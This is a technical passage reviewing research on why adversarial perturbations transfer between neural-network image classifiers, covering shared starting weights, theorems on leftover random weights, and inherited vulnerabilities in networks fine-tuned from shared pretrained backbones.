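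Wiedeman and Wang then varied how many layers two pathways shared. They built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, with two pathways in the middle. The decorrelation loss reduced the correlation between the pathways' features, and a classifier labelled the two reconstructions. In the first version, the pathways shared the outer four of their six layers. The researchers attacked both pathways at once and counted an image as correct if the classifier labelled at least one reconstruction correctly. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose when they separated four of the six layers, and rose again when they separated all six. A perturbation that corrupts a shared layer reaches both pathways. But the shared layers had the same weights during and after training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two networks only start with the same weights.

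### A theorem about accurate classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share perturbations, regardless of their architecture or training. The theorem assumes that a generator g produces each image from a list z of random numbers, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. It also assumes that g is smooth, meaning that two lists a distance r apart produce images that differ by at most ω(r), where ω is a fixed increasing function.

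There are two further conditions on the classifiers. They may disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, which is certain to hold if each is wrong on at most δ/2 of them. The probability that the first classifier outputs any particular class, plus δ, must also be no more than one half, although Fawzi and colleagues include this condition only to simplify the statement. Then, for at least a share

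1 − √(π/2) · e^(−r²/2) − 2δ

of the images, there is a perturbation no longer than ω(r) that changes both classifiers' answers.

The proof starts with all the lists z for which neither classifier outputs a given class, such as "cat". The last condition ensures that these lists have a total probability of at least one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most of the distribution then lies close to them. For example, at least 97.7% of it lies within a distance of 2, in any number of dimensions. Most lists that both classifiers label "cat" therefore have a nearby list that neither labels "cat", and the difference between the two lists' images is the shared perturbation. The term 2δ allows for images on which the classifiers already disagree.

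If r is 2 and each classifier is wrong on 2.5% of images, then δ is at most 0.05 and the theorem guarantees a shared perturbation for at least 73% of images. With 100 random numbers, the list z typically has a Euclidean length of about 10, so a change of length 2 is fairly small. In higher dimensions, it is even smaller relative to z.

The theorem proves only that a shared perturbation exists. The perturbation in the proof depends on both classifiers, so an attacker who runs PGD on one of them may find a different perturbation that doesn't work on the other. The perturbed image also comes from the generator and may belong to another class, in which case both classifiers would be right to change their predictions. The result is troubling only if the perturbation is too small to change what a person sees.

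Real perturbations are also much smaller than those the theory guarantees. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated a related bound for a single classifier, which guaranteed that a perturbation one tenth as long as the image would change the label for a quarter of images. For a VGG network, they found that perturbations more than 400 times shorter changed the label for the same share of images. The theorem shows that shared vulnerabilities don't require shared starting weights, but it can't explain why perturbations as small as the ones attackers use transfer so often.

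### Alignment after one training step

BenShmuel proposed a cause that doesn't require networks to have learned anything useful. Two fully connected networks, started independently, were trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, each on different batches of images. Their average angle fell from almost 90° to under 40° in one training step, while both still had an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy began to improve only at the third step for one network and the tenth for the other. Similar alignment appeared in convolutional networks and in a VGG-11 trained to distinguish goldfish from white sharks.

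The structure of the first layer helps explain this. Unit j in that layer computes aⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ, where x is the image and wⱼ is the unit's list of weights. These weights affect the loss only through aⱼ, and the derivative of aⱼ with respect to wⱼ is x itself. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η on a batch of N images changes the weights by

Δwⱼ = −(η/N) · Σᵢ cᵢⱼ xᵢ,  where cᵢⱼ = ∂Lᵢ/∂aⱼ

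Each update is therefore a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and the starting weights affect only the coefficients cᵢⱼ. A batch of 128 images spans at most 128 of the 3,072 dimensions. Two batches with no images in common still produce related updates because photographs resemble one another in overall brightness and smooth shading.

The same rule gives the input gradient for an attacked image:

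∇L(x, y) = Σⱼ cⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to aⱼ for that image. At first, the wⱼ are random and so is the gradient. If the first update is large enough to outweigh the starting weights, the gradient also becomes roughly a weighted sum of training images. The two networks' perturbations then have similar directions because both are combinations of similar photographs.

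BenShmuel supported both steps with measurements. The first updates of separate networks were already correlated. After an update large enough to make the starting weights negligible, the angle between each network's perturbations and its first-layer weights averaged 66° to 73°, compared with about 89° for random directions.

Whether the perturbations then transfer depends on their signs. BenShmuel folded all angles into the range 0° to 90°, so an average below 40° could include pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. The sum of images shows how this could happen. At the start of training, the network gives each label a probability of about one half, so dogs and cats enter the sum with coefficients of about +½ and −½. Write the average dog image as m + d/2 and the average cat image as m − d/2, so that m is what the two classes have in common and d is the difference between them. A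 batch of 70 dogs and 58 cats then gives

½ · 70(m + d/2) − ½ · 58(m − d/2) = 6m + 32d

plus a remainder from the individual images. A batch of 58 dogs and 70 cats gives −6m + 32d. In a network with one hidden layer, ignoring the remainder and any differences in which units are active, the perturbation for a given image points along this sum or directly against it, depending only on the image's label. If m is perpendicular to d and 20 times as long, the two networks' perturbations are about 150° apart. BenShmuel's method would record this as 30°, even though each perturbation would make the other network's correct answer more probable.

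The difference between the classes, d, enters both sums with the same sign, so it produces alignment that favours transfer. The sign of the common part's contribution, m, depends on which class is more numerous in the batch. BenShmuel measured angles rather than how often perturbations fooled the other network, so the small angles after one step don't by themselves prove that the perturbations transfer.

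The training algorithm determines how quickly the updates outweigh the starting weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so nearly every weight changes by the full learning rate. With a gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves a weight by 0.00001 and Adam moves it by 0.01. If the starting weights are typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size, Adam's first step is more than half as large as the weights themselves. Consistent with this, BenShmuel found strong early alignment with Adam even at modest learning rates, but with SGD only at much higher ones.

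Early alignment may also affect fully trained networks. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, using Adam with a learning rate of either 0.01 or 0.0001. Both pairs reached a steady state with about the same accuracy, but the perturbations were much more closely aligned at the higher rate. BenShmuel suggests that similar early updates may lead two networks towards similar final solutions. But the learning rate affects every step of training, so this comparison can't show that the first few steps caused the difference. A better test would use the higher rate only for those steps and the same lower rate afterwards.

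## What random starting weights leave in a trained network

Early training updates can outweigh the starting weights, but only in directions where the training images vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that a simple network keeps its random first-layer weights in all other directions, and that these weights make it vulnerable. This suggests that two networks with the same random start should share some vulnerabilities that networks with different starts don't. The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mostly indirect.

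### Vulnerability before training

Networks with random weights already have adversarial perturbations. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved this for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, input), as long as each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed that condition for two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues (2021) extended the result to a large family of ReLU networks of any constant depth. Montanari and Wu (2022) proved a similar result with weaker assumptions about the width and the type of unit.

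A rough calculation shows why this happens. Take a two-layer network with m hidden units, whose predicted label is the sign of

N(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁ · x) + … + uₘ · max(0, wₘ · x)

The input x has d values, each about 1 in size, so its length is about √d. The first-layer weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, so each wᵢ · x has a typical size of 1. Each output weight uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m at random, so most of the terms in N(x) cancel, and N(x) has a typical size of only 0.7. About half the units are active, meaning their input is positive. The input gradient of N is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over these units, and its length is also about 0.7. A step of length 1 is therefore typically enough to bring the output to zero. For comparison, an input with 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, would have a length of about 55.

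These perturbations are specific to one random draw. The gradients of two independent random networks are unrelated, which is why BenShmuel's pairs of networks started at almost 90°. Two copies of the same random network share every perturbation. Melamed and colleagues point out that results about random networks may not hold after training, so they looked for a part of the random start that training leaves in place.

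### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues analysed the two-layer network above. They assumed that gradient descent trains only the first layer, using the two-label cross-entropy loss, while the output weights keep their starting values. They also assumed that every training input lies in a linear subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ perpendicular directions in which no training input has any component. For example, if the corner pixels are black in every image and black has the value 0, each corner pixel is one of these directions.

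Each update to a unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in P as well. Let ŵᵢ be the part of wᵢ that is perpendicular to P. Training never changes ŵᵢ, and ŵᵢ has no effect on the network's output for any input x in P, because ŵᵢ · x is zero. But if an attacker adds a perturbation outside P, the network responds to it through weights that are still random.

Suppose an input has three values, (a, b, c), and c is 0 in all the training data. Each network has one unit with output weight +1 and one with output weight −1. The table compares three trained networks on the input (1, 0.8, 0), before and after an attacker raises c to 0.7.

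| Network | First unit's weights | Second unit's weights | Output at c = 0 | Output at c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, −0.6) | (−1, 2, 0.4) | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| B, same start as A | (1.5, −0.5, −0.6) | (−0.5, 1.5, 0.4) | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| C, different start | (2, −1, 0.5) | (−1, 2, −0.3) | 0.60 | 1.16 |

Networks A and B learned different weights for a and b, but their weights for c are still the random ones they both started with, so the same perturbation fools both. Network C learned the same weights for a and b as A and gives the same output on every training input, but the perturbation only strengthens its prediction.

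For a network with many units, Melamed and colleagues bounded the length of the input gradient's component outside P. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start, it is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

Here k is the number of hidden units active for the given input, m is the total number of hidden units, ℓ is the number of unused directions, and d is the number of input values. So k/m is the fraction of hidden units that are active, and ℓ/d is the fraction of the input space's dimensions that are unused.

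The component outside P is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the k active units. Each of the ℓ entries of ŵᵢ has variance 1/d, and uᵢ² is 1/m, so the squared length of the sum averages kℓ/md. Whether a unit is active depends only on the part of its weights inside P, so selecting the active units doesn't bias the ŵᵢ. In high dimensions, the squared length of a random normal vector rarely falls below half its average, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound.

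If half the units are active and ℓ/d is 0.9, the bound is √(0.5 × 0.9 / 2), or about 0.47, and the typical length is about 0.67. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 95%, which corresponds to an output of 3. If the network stayed linear, a step outside P of length 4.5 to 6.3, about a tenth of the input's length of 55, would reduce the output to zero.

### One direction for every image

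A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a specific perturbation and proved that it changes the label:

z = y₀ · α · (sum of ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ < 0 − sum of ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ > 0)

Here y₀ is the sign of the network's output for the original input, and α is a positive number that sets the length of z.

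Suppose y₀ is +1. For a unit with a negative output weight, z changes the unit's input by ŵᵢ · z. This contains the term α‖ŵᵢ‖², which is about αℓ/d, and products with the other units' random weights, which mostly cancel and total about α√(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the first term dominates, so the perturbation raises the input to every unit that lowers the output and, by the same reasoning, reduces the input to every unit that raises the output. With a large enough α, the output becomes negative.

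The direction of z depends only on the starting weights and the predicted sign, so the same direction works for every input in P with the same predicted label, and the opposite direction works for inputs with the other label. The required length depends on the input. A perturbation that works on many inputs is called universal.

The theorem's conditions are strict for networks of realistic size. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues describe as a technical limitation. With 3,072 input values and 90% of the directions unused, this allows at most eight hidden units. The theorem also guarantees only that the length of z is at most

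8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to the prediction. If these are a quarter of all units and the output is 3, the limit is 143, more than twice the length of the input. If the same units stay active, a direct estimate puts the necessary length at only about 6. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the perturbation's length grows with the dimensions than about its size in any particular network.

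An iterative attack follows the gradient instead of z, but the part of its first L2 step that lies outside P has an expected cosine of about √(k/m) with z, which is 0.71 when half the units are active. An ordinary attack should therefore move the input a considerable distance along the universal direction.

### What a shared random start would imply

The theorem of Melamed and colleagues suggests a prediction about transfer, though their experiments didn't compare pairs of networks. If two networks have the same random start and learn from different images in the same subspace P, or from the same images in a different order, both keep the same ŵᵢ and uᵢ. Their universal directions are therefore identical for any input to which they give the same label. With independent starts, the two directions are unrelated vectors in ℓ dimensions, with a typical cosine of 1/√ℓ. For 2,765 unused directions,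 that is 0.019, so the vectors are almost perpendicular.

For the gradients that attacks actually follow, the agreement also depends on which units are active. In two networks with the same start, the cosine between the gradient components outside P is roughly

(number of units active in both) / √(k_A · k_B)

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of active units in each network. If half the units are active in each network and the two sets are unrelated, a quarter of the units are active in both, so the cosine is about 0.5. It would be higher if training left the active sets similar. With independent starts, it would be close to zero however much the sets overlapped.

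A gradient also has a component inside P. This component depends on what the network learned, and networks with different starts can share it. Suppose, for illustration, that it has length 1, that its cosine between any two networks is 0.3, and that the component outside P has length 0.67. The cosine between the whole gradients is then 0.21 with independent starts and 0.36 with a shared start and unrelated active sets. If the target were linear, the transferred attack would need 4.8 times the direct attack's budget with independent starts and 2.8 times with a shared start. A shared start should matter less when the component outside P is smaller.

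### Departures from the theorem in practice

Real images lie only near a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a dataset varies most. For CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% and 153 account for 95%. The remaining directions still account for 5% of the variance, so the weights along them receive small updates, which add up over thousands of steps.

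The learning rate determines how quickly these updates replace the random starting weights. In a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies what remains of the starting weight in a given direction by 1 − ηv, where η is the learning rate and v is the variance of the data in that direction. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the last 2,856 directions have an average variance of about 0.0034. At that variance, about 97% of the starting weight remains after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, but only 3% remains at a rate of 0.1. Most of these directions probably keep more of their starting weight than these figures suggest, because a few with larger variance raise the average. With cross-entropy loss, updates also shrink as the network fits its training images, which would slow the replacement further.

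Adam can change weights outside the data subspace even when the theorem's assumption about the data holds exactly. Suppose every input is a multiple of (2, 1). The gradient for a unit's weights is then also a multiple of (2, 1), so plain gradient descent never moves the weights in the perpendicular direction, (1, −2). But Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so the update is a multiple of (1, 1), which has a component along (1, −2). Adam would still not change the weight of a pixel that is always zero, because its gradient is zero at every step.

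Weight decay shrinks the leftover weights directly. This common technique, also called L2 regularization, adds ½λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss. Melamed and colleagues showed that the leftover part after T steps is

ŵᵢ(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ · ŵᵢ(0)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 2% remains after 78,000 steps, or roughly 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Many training procedures also use momentum, which would leave far less. Weight decay doesn't change the direction of ŵᵢ, so two networks with the same start would still agree perfectly in this direction. But the direction would contribute so little to their gradients that the agreement would hardly affect an attack.

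Smaller starting weights have a similar effect. If their standard deviation is β instead of 1/√d, the gradient component outside P very likely has length at most β√(2kℓ/m). Melamed and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network by dividing the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors, using MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. With smaller starting weights, PGD needed longer perturbations when it could move anywhere or only outside the subspace. Attacks confined to the subspace were hardly affected. This is more direct evidence that leftover starting weights cause vulnerability, though only for data that fit the theorem's assumption exactly.

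The theorem also assumes that the output weights don't change. If training changes them, the first-layer parts ŵᵢ stay fixed, but two networks with the same starting weights may combine them differently. For example, if the output weights keep equal sizes but a tenth of them have opposite signs in the two networks, the cosine between the universal directions falls from 1 to 0.8. Melamed and colleagues trained all the layers in several small experiments, one of which used seven points on a line in a plane. The decision boundary still passed close to the points. Dividing the starting weights by three or adding weight decay moved it much further away.

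They found the same pattern in a five-layer network. In a fully connected network of any depth, plain gradient descent still leaves the part of the first-layer weights outside the subspace at its starting value. The input gradient outside P is again a weighted sum of the ŵⱼ, but in a deeper network the coefficients depend on all the later layers. Two networks with the same start therefore share the ŵⱼ, while networks with independent starts have unrelated ŵⱼ. Even with the same start, the gradients outside P agree only if the later layers also respond to the units in similar ways.

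Convolutional networks probably leave fewer directions unused. A first-layer filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights and is trained on every patch of every image. Small image patches are likely to vary at least a little in all 27 directions, so gradient descent would update every weight. The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, which make up most of the image classifiers in transfer experiments.

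### How much of the start survives ordinary training

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a trained network depends on its starting weights. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales for the starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5, and ten seeds per scale. They then calculated the spread, which is the difference between the best and worst average test accuracy across the scales. A spread of zero means the starting scale made no difference to average accuracy.

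| Training procedure, batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, L2 regularization of 0.01 | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and augmentation | 0.0 points |

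With plain SGD at the lowest learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale of starting weights to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy stayed above 99.5%. Fitting the training labels therefore doesn't remove the influence of the starting weights. At that learning rate, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the spread in test accuracy. Smaller batches reduced the spread, particularly at higher learning rates.

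These results agree with the calculations above about learning rates, Adam and weight decay. They suggest that leftover weights matter most in networks trained gently and without regularization, and little after a standard tuned procedure. However, Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights, not the random draw. Even if accuracy were the same at every starting scale, two networks could still have different vulnerabilities because of their seeds.

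Studies of language models have found traces of their specific random starting weights after training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares trained models with untrained networks made from various seeds, using a statistical test on their internal activations. The test matched the trained models to their own starting weights (p < 0.01) and distinguished models trained from different seeds, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. But a statistical test can detect an effect that is much too small to influence an attack.

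Data order also leaves traces, even in models with the same starting weights. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could learn to tell language models apart by their text when they differed in data order but not in starting weights, or the reverse.

### Experiments that vary the seed

Many transfer experiments use networks with different random starting weights, but these experiments alone can't show the effect of sharing those weights. *TREND* (2020), a study of how to combine networks into robust ensembles, trained ten networks with different seeds for each of several architectures. For ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, 8,166 adversarial images transferred, with a variation of only 104 between seeds. The paper concludes that initialization plays no significant role in transfer, while the choice of training algorithm does. Perturbations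 from SGD-trained networks transferred well to Adam-trained ones, but not the other way round.

The small variation shows that no seed made a network an unusually good or bad source, but not what would happen if the source and target had the same seed. Similarly, finding that any two strangers have about the same number of genes in common would not tell us how many two siblings share.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used a larger set of 102 classifiers, two as sources and 100 as targets. All had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. This design can measure how much an attacker's success depends on the source's starting weights. But it can't measure the effect of sharing starting weights either, because no two classifiers shared them.

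Changing the seed alone made transfer fail in at least one setting. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained 40 examples of an unknown linear function, each with a list of 20 numbers and the function's value for that list. The transformer then had to predict the value for a new list at the end of the prompt. The attacker replaced the lists in three examples with lists optimised over 100 gradient steps to make the transformer output a chosen wrong value.

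Anwar and colleagues then gave the altered prompts to other transformers with the same architecture but different seeds. They measured the squared difference between the target's output and the value the attacker wanted. The attacks transferred well between transformers with three or six layers. They transferred progressively worse between larger ones, with up to 16 layers, although the networks performed similarly on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers with different seeds may learn different methods for solving the same problem.

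The leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues describe probably don't explain this result, because the numbers in the training prompts came from a normal distribution that varies equally in all 20 dimensions, so the inputs had no unused directions. The result shows only that some difference between the training runs mattered. The seed may have determined the random training problems as well as the starting weights, and Anwar and colleagues trained no pairs with the same starting weights for comparison. Their attacks were also targeted, which makes transfer harder, and had no limit on the size of the changes, so their findings may not apply to small, untargeted perturbations of images.

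### Experiments that share the random start

Two networks with the same random starting weights can soon diverge if they see the training data in different orders. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of identical copies with different data orders and random image alterations. They averaged the two copies' final weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each resulting network. If the error stayed low for every proportion, they treated the copies as having reached the same connected low-error region.

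Only the smallest network, a LeNet trained on MNIST, passed this test when the copies shared nothing but their random start. For the other networks, which included ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, some mixtures did no better than random guessing. The copies did reach the same region if they separated later, after sharing the first part of training:

| Network | Shared training needed |
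|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

For these networks, the random starting weights alone therefore don't determine which region training reaches, but the starting weights and a short period of shared training together do. Kwok and colleagues found that even with the same data order, changing a single weight early in training reliably led otherwise identical runs to different regions, while the same change later did not. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks trained with a longer warm-up, a period in which the learning rate gradually rises.

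The exceptions resemble the networks in Melamed and colleagues' theorem. Frankle and colleagues cite a study in which Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks from the same starting weights on separate parts of MNIST, and these networks also ended in the same region. Shared random starting weights may therefore affect transfer most in small, shallow, fully connected networks, where training moves the copies apart least and leaves many first-layer weights unchanged.

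Copies that reach different regions may still share vulnerabilities, since distance between weights is a poor guide to transfer. Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that the two copies labeled differently. For ordinary networks, the count stayed about the same however long the copies had trained together, even once they reached the same region. For sparse versions of ResNet-20, with most of their weights removed, the count fell from about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images when copies shared only the starting weights to about 350 when they also shared early training. Part of this drop came from higher accuracy. Frankle and colleagues didn't test adversarial perturbations on any of the pairs.

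Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, measured transfer between subnetworks drawn from one ResNet-18 with random weights that were never trained. They searched for which weights to keep and set the rest to zero, so that each subnetwork would classify images correctly even under attack. The subnetworks kept different shares of the weights, and PGD perturbations computed on one were much less effective against the others.

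This may still be consistent with the prediction that a shared start helps transfer, because the subnetworks may have had few weights in common. If one subnetwork keeps 5% of the weights and another keeps 30%, they share at most a sixth of the larger one's weights, and only about a twentieth if the choices were unrelated. The search also selected subnetworks for their resistance to attack, which could have removed the weaknesses that a shared start would otherwise produce. Fu and colleagues didn't compare these transfer rates with those between subnetworks of independent random networks, so the effect of the common source remains unknown.

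The closest evidence about ordinary image classifiers comes from Woerl and colleagues, who found that input gradients varied somewhat less between ResNet-18 networks with the same starting weights. If their average signal-to-noise ratios describe a typical image, the cosine between two networks' gradients would be about 0.33 with different starts and 0.41 with the same start. For a linear target, a transferred attack would then need 3.1 times the perturbation budget of a direct attack with different starts and 2.5 times with the same start. This suggests that a shared random start helps transfer only modestly. But the evidence covers only gradients at clean images, and the advantage could grow or shrink over the steps of an iterative attack.

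### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare transfer rates between networks with the same starting weights and networks with different ones while keeping everything else equal. Such an experiment would need two groups of network pairs, all with the same architecture, training images and training procedure. The two networks in every pair would be trained with different data orders. They would have the same starting weights in one group and different starting weights in the other, so any gap in transfer between the groups would come from the starting weights.

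The researchers would run the same iterative attack on every source network and count only images that both the source and the target classified correctly before the attack. They would report how often the attack fooled the source and how often the same perturbation also fooled the target. They should also measure how closely the final perturbations align, and compare that with the alignment between two attacks on one network from different starting points. If transfer varies as little between seeds as it did in *TREND*, twenty pairs per group would probably be enough to detect a difference of one or two percentage points.

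The experiment should also vary the training procedure. If the effect comes from what remains of the starting weights after training, sharing them should increase transfer most in fully connected networks trained by plain SGD at a low learning rate, and hardly at all in networks trained with strong weight decay. Having the copies share the first 0%, 3% or 20% of training before separating, as Frankle and colleagues did, would show whether shared starting weights are enough or the copies must also share early updates.

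A further test could isolate the effect of the leftover weights. Researchers could train two fully connected networks from the same start on images projected onto a subspace, then replace the part of one network's first-layer weights outside that subspace with new random values. This would not change the network's outputs on clean images in the subspace. If transfer between the two networks then fell to the level of pairs with independent starts, the leftover weights must have caused the extra transfer. If transfer stayed above that level, the shared start must also have influenced what the networks learned from the data.

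## Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights

Unlike random starting weights, pretrained weights contain information about images, because an earlier training run has adapted them to edges, textures and parts of objects. A network fine-tuned from these weights starts with useful features that are already vulnerable to certain small perturbations. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights should therefore share more weaknesses than two networks trained from the same random weights. In the latter, what remains of the starting weights after training matters mainly in directions where the training images barely vary. How many weaknesses the fine-tuned networks share depends heavily on how far fine-tuning moves their weights.

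### Why shared features align gradients

A fine-tuned network has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into a label. Partial fine-tuning freezes the backbone and trains the head. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, usually with a lower learning rate for the backbone.

Let f(x) be the list of features for an image x, and suppose the head computes the score v · f(x). By the chain rule, the input gradient of the score is

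Jᵀv

where J is the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. J depends only on the backbone, so two networks with the same frozen backbone have the same J for every image and differ only in v.

For example, suppose raising pixel p by one unit raises the first feature by 10, and raising pixel q by one unit raises the second feature by 1. Network A's head has weights (1, 1) and network B's has weights (1, −1), so the heads are perpendicular. But the networks' input gradients, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine of 0.98 because the more sensitive first feature dominates both.

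If B's weights were (−1, 1), the cosine would be −0.98 and A's perturbation would not transfer. A negative cosine matters less when there are many classes, because moving the features far in almost any direction is likely to change the label.

Full fine-tuning also changes J, so the chain rule no longer guarantees that two networks respond to pixels in the same way. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are much more stable, which suggests that their features may change only slowly, but the effect on transfer has to be measured.

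### Weaknesses inherited from ImageNet

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ones fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. They used seven datasets, including their own Alphabet dataset of noisy letter images. They attacked each network directly with ten-step PGD and a very small L-infinity budget of 0.5, apparently on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under attack for six of the datasets.

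| Dataset | Trained from scratch | Only the head fine-tuned | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 86.5% / 3.4% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 56.0% | 88.0% / 8.2% | 92.0% / 27.9% |
| Cars | 74.5% / 53.6% | 41.9% / 0.1% | 81.3% / 18.6% |
| Food | 74.5% / 28.2% | 58.6% / 0.7% | 78.9% / 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 78.5% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 1.3% |
| Alphabet | 100.0% / 99.9% | 59.6% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 2.9% |

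Fully fine-tuned networks roughly matched or beat networks trained from scratch on clean images, but were much less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, pretraining brought almost no benefit on clean images and removed nearly all robustness. Networks with frozen backbones were the most vulnerable.

PGD exaggerates the gap on some datasets. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. With the same budget, the network trained from scratch had an accuracy of only 3.5% on Cars, compared with 2.5% for the fine-tuned one. On Pets the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. So PGD had missed many perturbations that fool the networks trained from scratch. The gap remained large on CIFAR-10 (18.6% against 0.4%) and Alphabet (99.7% against 0.0%). On Flowers it reversed, with 3.5% for the network trained from scratch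 and 11.4% for the fine-tuned one.

A vulnerable network need not have the same weaknesses as the network it started from, so Zhang and colleagues tested for inheritance more directly. They computed universal perturbations on the original ImageNet network and applied them to fine-tuned networks and to networks trained from scratch. The perturbations clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected the others. In a related test on Alphabet, a universal perturbation computed on the finished fine-tuned network already worked at the beginning of fine-tuning, so the network must have had this weakness before it learned anything about letters.

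The internal features show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared the networks' features using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely linear combinations of one network's features match those of another. On most datasets, the fine-tuned network's features were more similar to those of the ImageNet network than to those of the network trained from scratch on the same target data.

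Adding adversarially perturbed images to ImageNet pretraining, with ordinary fine-tuning afterward, raised accuracy under PGD from 15.7% to 75.4% on Pets and from 1.3% to 66.1% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by about four points on Pets and hardly changed on CIFAR-10. Robustness therefore also passed through the starting weights, which is good evidence that the weights themselves affect the vulnerability.

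Zhang and colleagues attribute the inherited weakness to non-robust features that the network learned from ImageNet. They found that fine-tuned networks generally lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the target images were less like ImageNet's. Perhaps the visible features that help identify ImageNet objects don't help much with letters, so the head has to rely on the backbone's other features. Larger networks lost a smaller share of their accuracy, with averages ranging from 81% for ResNet-18 to 69% for the largest network.

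### What an attacker gains from knowing the backbone

Many developers fine-tune publicly available networks, so an attacker may be able to download the weights a target started from. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* measures how much these weights help an attacker. The researchers produced 352 networks by fine-tuning backbones from 21 families, all pretrained on unlabeled images. They used four datasets, kept the backbone either frozen or trainable, and gave the head either one or three new layers.

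Each network served as a target for attacks computed on the other networks from the same backbone. Each backbone has 16 variants, which make 240 ordered pairs, and there are about 5,000 pairs across all backbones. The study's total is about 20,000 comparisons, so it seems to count each pair under several attacks.

The researchers then asked which differences between source and target reduced transfer most. Transfer fell most when the attacker didn't know whether the target's backbone was frozen, and second most when the attacker didn't know the target's dataset. The number of new layers mattered least. When the target had a frozen backbone, transferred attacks were almost as successful as direct ones, as expected from the shared J. Attacks on fully fine-tuned targets were much less successful, and knowing more about the target's training hardly improved them.

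The study also tests a "backbone attack", which doesn't require a fine-tuned source network at all. It uses PGD to increase

1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

where x is the clean image, x′ is the perturbed one and f is the public backbone. The attack therefore tries to turn the list of features away from its original direction, without considering any label. At the clean image the two lists are identical and this gradient is zero, so the attack starts from a random point within the budget.

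On average, the backbone attack transferred better than almost all attacks from fine-tuned sources and approached the success of direct attacks. This is probably because an attack on a fine-tuned source changes the features that the source's own head uses, while another head may rely on different ones. The backbone attack also beat an attack that could only query the target, but this was an easy comparison because the query attack was allowed only ten queries per image. According to the paper, such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

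The paper gives average transfer rates for each backbone and dataset. Five of the backbones were pretrained to colour greyscale images, and their results differ sharply from those of the others.

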